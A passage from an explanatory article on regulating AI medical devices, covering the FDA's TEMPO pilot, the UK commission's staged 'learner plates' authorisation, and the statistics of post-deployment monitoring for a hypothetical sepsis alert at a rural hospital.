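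European law is less settled. Under the AI Act, changes that a company specified at its first assessment do not trigger a new one. But Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* points out that the Medical Device Regulation has no matching exemption, and companies must tell their notified body about changes. A company could therefore have to report a change even if it specified that change at its first assessment.

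### The TEMPO pilot

The United States is already trying a version of this trade. In December 2025 the FDA launched TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that help people manage chronic conditions. The pilot depends on ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment model that began in July 2026 and ties payments to measurable improvements in patients' health.

According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, manufacturers must be based in the United States and not already have authorisation for the use in question. The device must support clinician-supervised outpatient care and must not present a potential for serious risk. The pilot covers four groups of conditions: early risks such as high blood pressure and prediabetes; diabetes, kidney disease and cardiovascular disease; chronic musculoskeletal pain; and depression or anxiety. The FDA expects to choose up to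 about ten manufacturers for each group. The invented sepsis alert would be ineligible because it is for inpatients and its mistakes can be fatal.

For these companies, the FDA may decide not to enforce the requirement for authorisation before sale, the rules on investigational devices, or its rules on informed consent and ethics review. This applies only when clinicians use the device within ACCESS. However, Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door* explains that ACCESS organisations must obtain "enhanced consent" from patients. They have to tell patients that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the FDA will receive certain data.

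In return, companies must collect, monitor and report data on how their devices perform in real use. The FDA also expects them to eventually apply for ordinary authorisation. It suggests that candidates supply existing safety data, performance goals, a statistical analysis plan, a timetable for applying, and a plan for interim reports, perhaps every six months, on matters such as adverse events and new risks.

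Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* lists four participants as of 21 August 2026:

- Dexcom combines glucose readings with AI-driven advice to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes and to improve blood sugar control.
- SonderMind is developing a smartphone app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety, for use alongside therapy or medication.
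- Limbic is developing an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety.
- Cadence Solutions helps clinicians adjust medication for adults with stage 2 hypertension, the more severe range of high blood pressure.

Limbic's and Cadence's products use generative AI. When the FDA selected Dexcom for the TEMPO pilot, it stated that it had not yet evaluated how effective the pilot's devices are for these uses (*Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, 2026). In September, Landi reported that Medicare was expanding the ACCESS payment model (*CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*, 2026). TEMPO has its own list of eligible conditions, so the expansion does not automatically admit new kinds of device to the pilot.

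The exclusion of serious risk is sensible but hard to apply. A wrong change to blood pressure medication can make an older person faint, and a voice agent for people with depression may talk to someone who is suicidal. The FDA is counting on clinicians to catch such problems, so the interim reports should show how often clinicians had to intervene.

The data may also make products look better than they are. People often start treatment for blood pressure when their readings are unusually high, and such readings tend to fall somewhat by the next measurement even if nothing changes. The FDA's list of suggested information does not mention a comparison group. Without one, a company could easily credit its software with this fall. Paying organisations when patients improve gives them a good reason to measure outcomes, but also a reason to enrol the patients most likely to improve.

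When the FDA announced the pilot, Hogan Lovells noted that the announcement gave no limit on how long a device could stay in the pilot, no process for leaving or being removed, and no clear consequence if the data were negative or inconclusive. It was also unclear whether a company could run one pilot after another. The FDA has since said it expects to discuss application dates with each participant, which is helpful but is not a public deadline.

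### Britain's learner plates

In Britain, the commission that the MHRA set up to advise on new rules reported on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its main proposal, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates, is that new AI models would first be used under close supervision and tight restrictions. They would receive fuller authorisation only after they have proved safe and performed well in real use.

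The commission also wants products to be monitored throughout their lives and the public to be able to look up safety information about a specific device, including adverse incidents. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and have a process for reporting declines. The MHRA would improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and clinicians report suspected problems with medicines and devices. The MHRA would also gain stronger enforcement powers, including fines, and clear ways to authorise planned changes in advance.

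Many manufacturers currently place their software in the self-declared lowest-risk class. The commission thinks some of these products may need more oversight before hospitals use them, so it does not simply want to replace early checks with later ones.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Bone's *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report* (2026) quotes the government as saying that this commits the UK "to developing" a new approach, so acceptance does not itself change what a company must do. The MHRA opened applications for a third phase of the AI Airlock on the same day. This phase will focus on postmarket surveillance, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare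 recommendations published* (2026).

The choice of early sites could undermine the staged route. HTN reports that early deployments might take place at healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. That makes the first stage safer, but those providers will probably have good data, specialist staff and laboratories that stay open. An alert could complete its supervised stage at five such hospitals without being tested under the conditions that make it fail at the rural one. The regulator should therefore require some less well-equipped hospitals to take part, with extra support, before it grants full authorisation.

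Support will be expensive. Jennifer Dixon runs the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner. She said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

### Why declines are hard to see

Few products seem to have a monitoring plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. Some companies may have unpublished plans.

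Dolin and colleagues want to replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests that have known error rates. One test asks whether the data have changed since before deployment. If they have, another asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, written τ:

M₀ − M₁ > τ

where M₀ is performance before deployment and M₁ is performance now. For the sepsis alert, M could be sensitivity and τ could be 0.05, which would allow a fall from 80% to 75%. If the fall is too large, the hospital looks for the groups of patients most affected and collects more data on them, since an average can hide a decline in one group.

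Tests on the inputs can detect differences quickly. If 40% of rural patients have no recent blood results, compared with 0.1% of city patients, the difference will be clear after the first ten or twenty rural patients. But the hospital could have found it in its old records before installing the alert.

Tests of performance are slower because someone has to establish which patients had sepsis. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that this information is often late, expensive or unavailable. Their proposal also excludes language models and covers only predictive models, so it does not solve the problem for the products that prompted the FDA's question.

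Undiagnosed cases can make an alert look more sensitive than it is. Suppose the rural hospital has 40 patients with sepsis in a year. The alert catches 26, staff identify another eight, and nobody diagnoses the last six. The records then contain only 34 cases, so the alert's sensitivity appears to be 76%, above its 75% criterion, when it is actually 65%.

Good care can also hide errors. A nurse may notice a patient the alert missed and arrange antibiotics before any organ fails. The patient never meets the definition of sepsis, so the lack of an alert looks correct in the records. If the company later retrains the model on these records, the model may learn to rate patients with similar readings as low-risk.

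To find missed cases, experts could review a random sample of patients who triggered no alert, without knowing what the software had predicted. This would be slow. If 4% of patients have sepsis and the alert catches 65% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others, about 1.6% of the patients without an alert have sepsis, so a reviewer would have to read about 63 records to find one missed case. The reviewer also could not be sure what would have happened to a patient who got early treatment if they had not received it.

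Incident reports, like recalls, would probably miss a gradual decline. If sensitivity falls steadily from 80% to 65% over three years, missed cases at this hospital rise from eight a year to 14. Staff are unlikely to notice an increase of two each year.

### How long the rural hospital would wait

The hospital could instead count its sepsis cases and test whether sensitivity has fallen. Let s₀ be the old sensitivity and s₁ the new one. The number of sepsis cases it needs after the fall is approximately

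n = [1.645 × √(s₀(1 − s₀)) + 0.842 × √(s₁(1 − s₁))]² / (s₀ − s₁)²

The constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and give an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in sensitivity. For a fall from 0.80 to 0.65, n is about 50 sepsis cases. If 4% of inpatients have sepsis, the hospital would need to treat about 1,250 inpatients to see that many cases, which takes 15 months at 1,000 inpatients a year. During that time the alert would miss about 17 or 18 patients with sepsis, compared with 10 if sensitivity had stayed at 0.80.

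This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that sensitivity falls suddenly and that the hospital tests once, knows the old sensitivity exactly and identifies every case. The wait is much longer if some of these assumptions are relaxed or if the hospital is looking for a smaller fall.

| Situation | Patients treated after the fall | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fall to 0.65, with every case identified | 1,250 | 15 months |
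| Fall to 0.65, but experts check a random half of the patients | 2,500 | 2.5 years |
| Fall to 0.65, with the old sensitivity estimated from an equal number of the hospital's own cases | About 2,700 | 2.7 years |
| Fall to 0.75, with every case identified | About 10,500 | 10.5 years |

Pooling data helps when sensitivity falls at every hospital. A hundred such hospitals would have 50 sepsis cases between them in less than five days, so a bad software update would show up soon after doctors confirmed the diagnoses. But if the alert deteriorated at only one hospital, pooled sensitivity would fall from 80% to 79.85%, which is too small a change to notice. Testing each hospital separately would produce about five false alarms in every round.

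A better approach is to group hospitals by features that could affect the alert. If ten of them have laboratories that close at night, those ten would together have 50 cases in about six and a half weeks. But the company has to know about laboratory hours to form this group, which is more likely if it has already tested the alert without night-time results.

The same formula applies to old records. If the alert's sensitivity at the rural hospital would be only 65% from the first day, testing it on about 1,250 past admissions could reveal this before any patient depended on it.

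### Dividing the work between testing and monitoring

| Flaw | When to look for it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Missing blood results or older monitors | Before approval | Old records and side-by-side measurements can reveal it |
| Wrong units at a new hospital | Before switching on there | A few test records can reveal it |
| A rare failure that could kill | Before approval, through a deliberate search | One hospital may see too few cases to detect it |
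| A new weakness after retraining | Before each update | The company can rerun its robustness tests |
| An update to other equipment that changes the inputs | After approval | The update may not exist yet |
| Clinicians who check less over time | Mostly after approval | The habit develops with use |
| Unexpected conversations with a chatbot | After a basic safety test, under supervision | No archive contains them |

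Flaws that a system has from the start are generally cheaper and safer to find before approval. Monitoring is more useful for catching later changes, especially when outcomes are known quickly and mistakes are reversible. It suits a blood pressure programme much better than a sepsis alert, because patients can measure their blood pressure at home every day.

A staged scheme needs a rule for stopping early. For example, the regulator could pause the sepsis alert if it missed eight or more of the first 20 sepsis cases. An alert with a true sensitivity of 80% would have only a 3% chance of triggering the pause, while one with a sensitivity of 50% would have an 87% chance. But an alert with a sensitivity of 65% would have only a 40% chance, so the rule would stop most very bad products while letting many inadequate ones continue.

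The scheme therefore also needs exit criteria, which a product must meet to leave supervision. An alert with a true sensitivity of 80% needs about 560 sepsis cases to show convincingly that its sensitivity exceeds 75%. One rural hospital would take 14 years to supply that many cases, but 14 similar hospitals could do it in one year. The regulator has to make this calculation before the supervised stage begins, or the stage may end with too little data to decide whether the product meets the criteria. It should also require the company to complete, before approval, any robustness tests that can be run on existing records.

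Finally, someone needs the power to end the trial, and hospitals need a way to manage without the product. The regulator could let the supervised authorisation expire on a fixed date unless the company has met the exit criteria. Otherwise, a company with disappointing data can keep selling the software while it collects more data, and additional hospitals will come to depend on the product.
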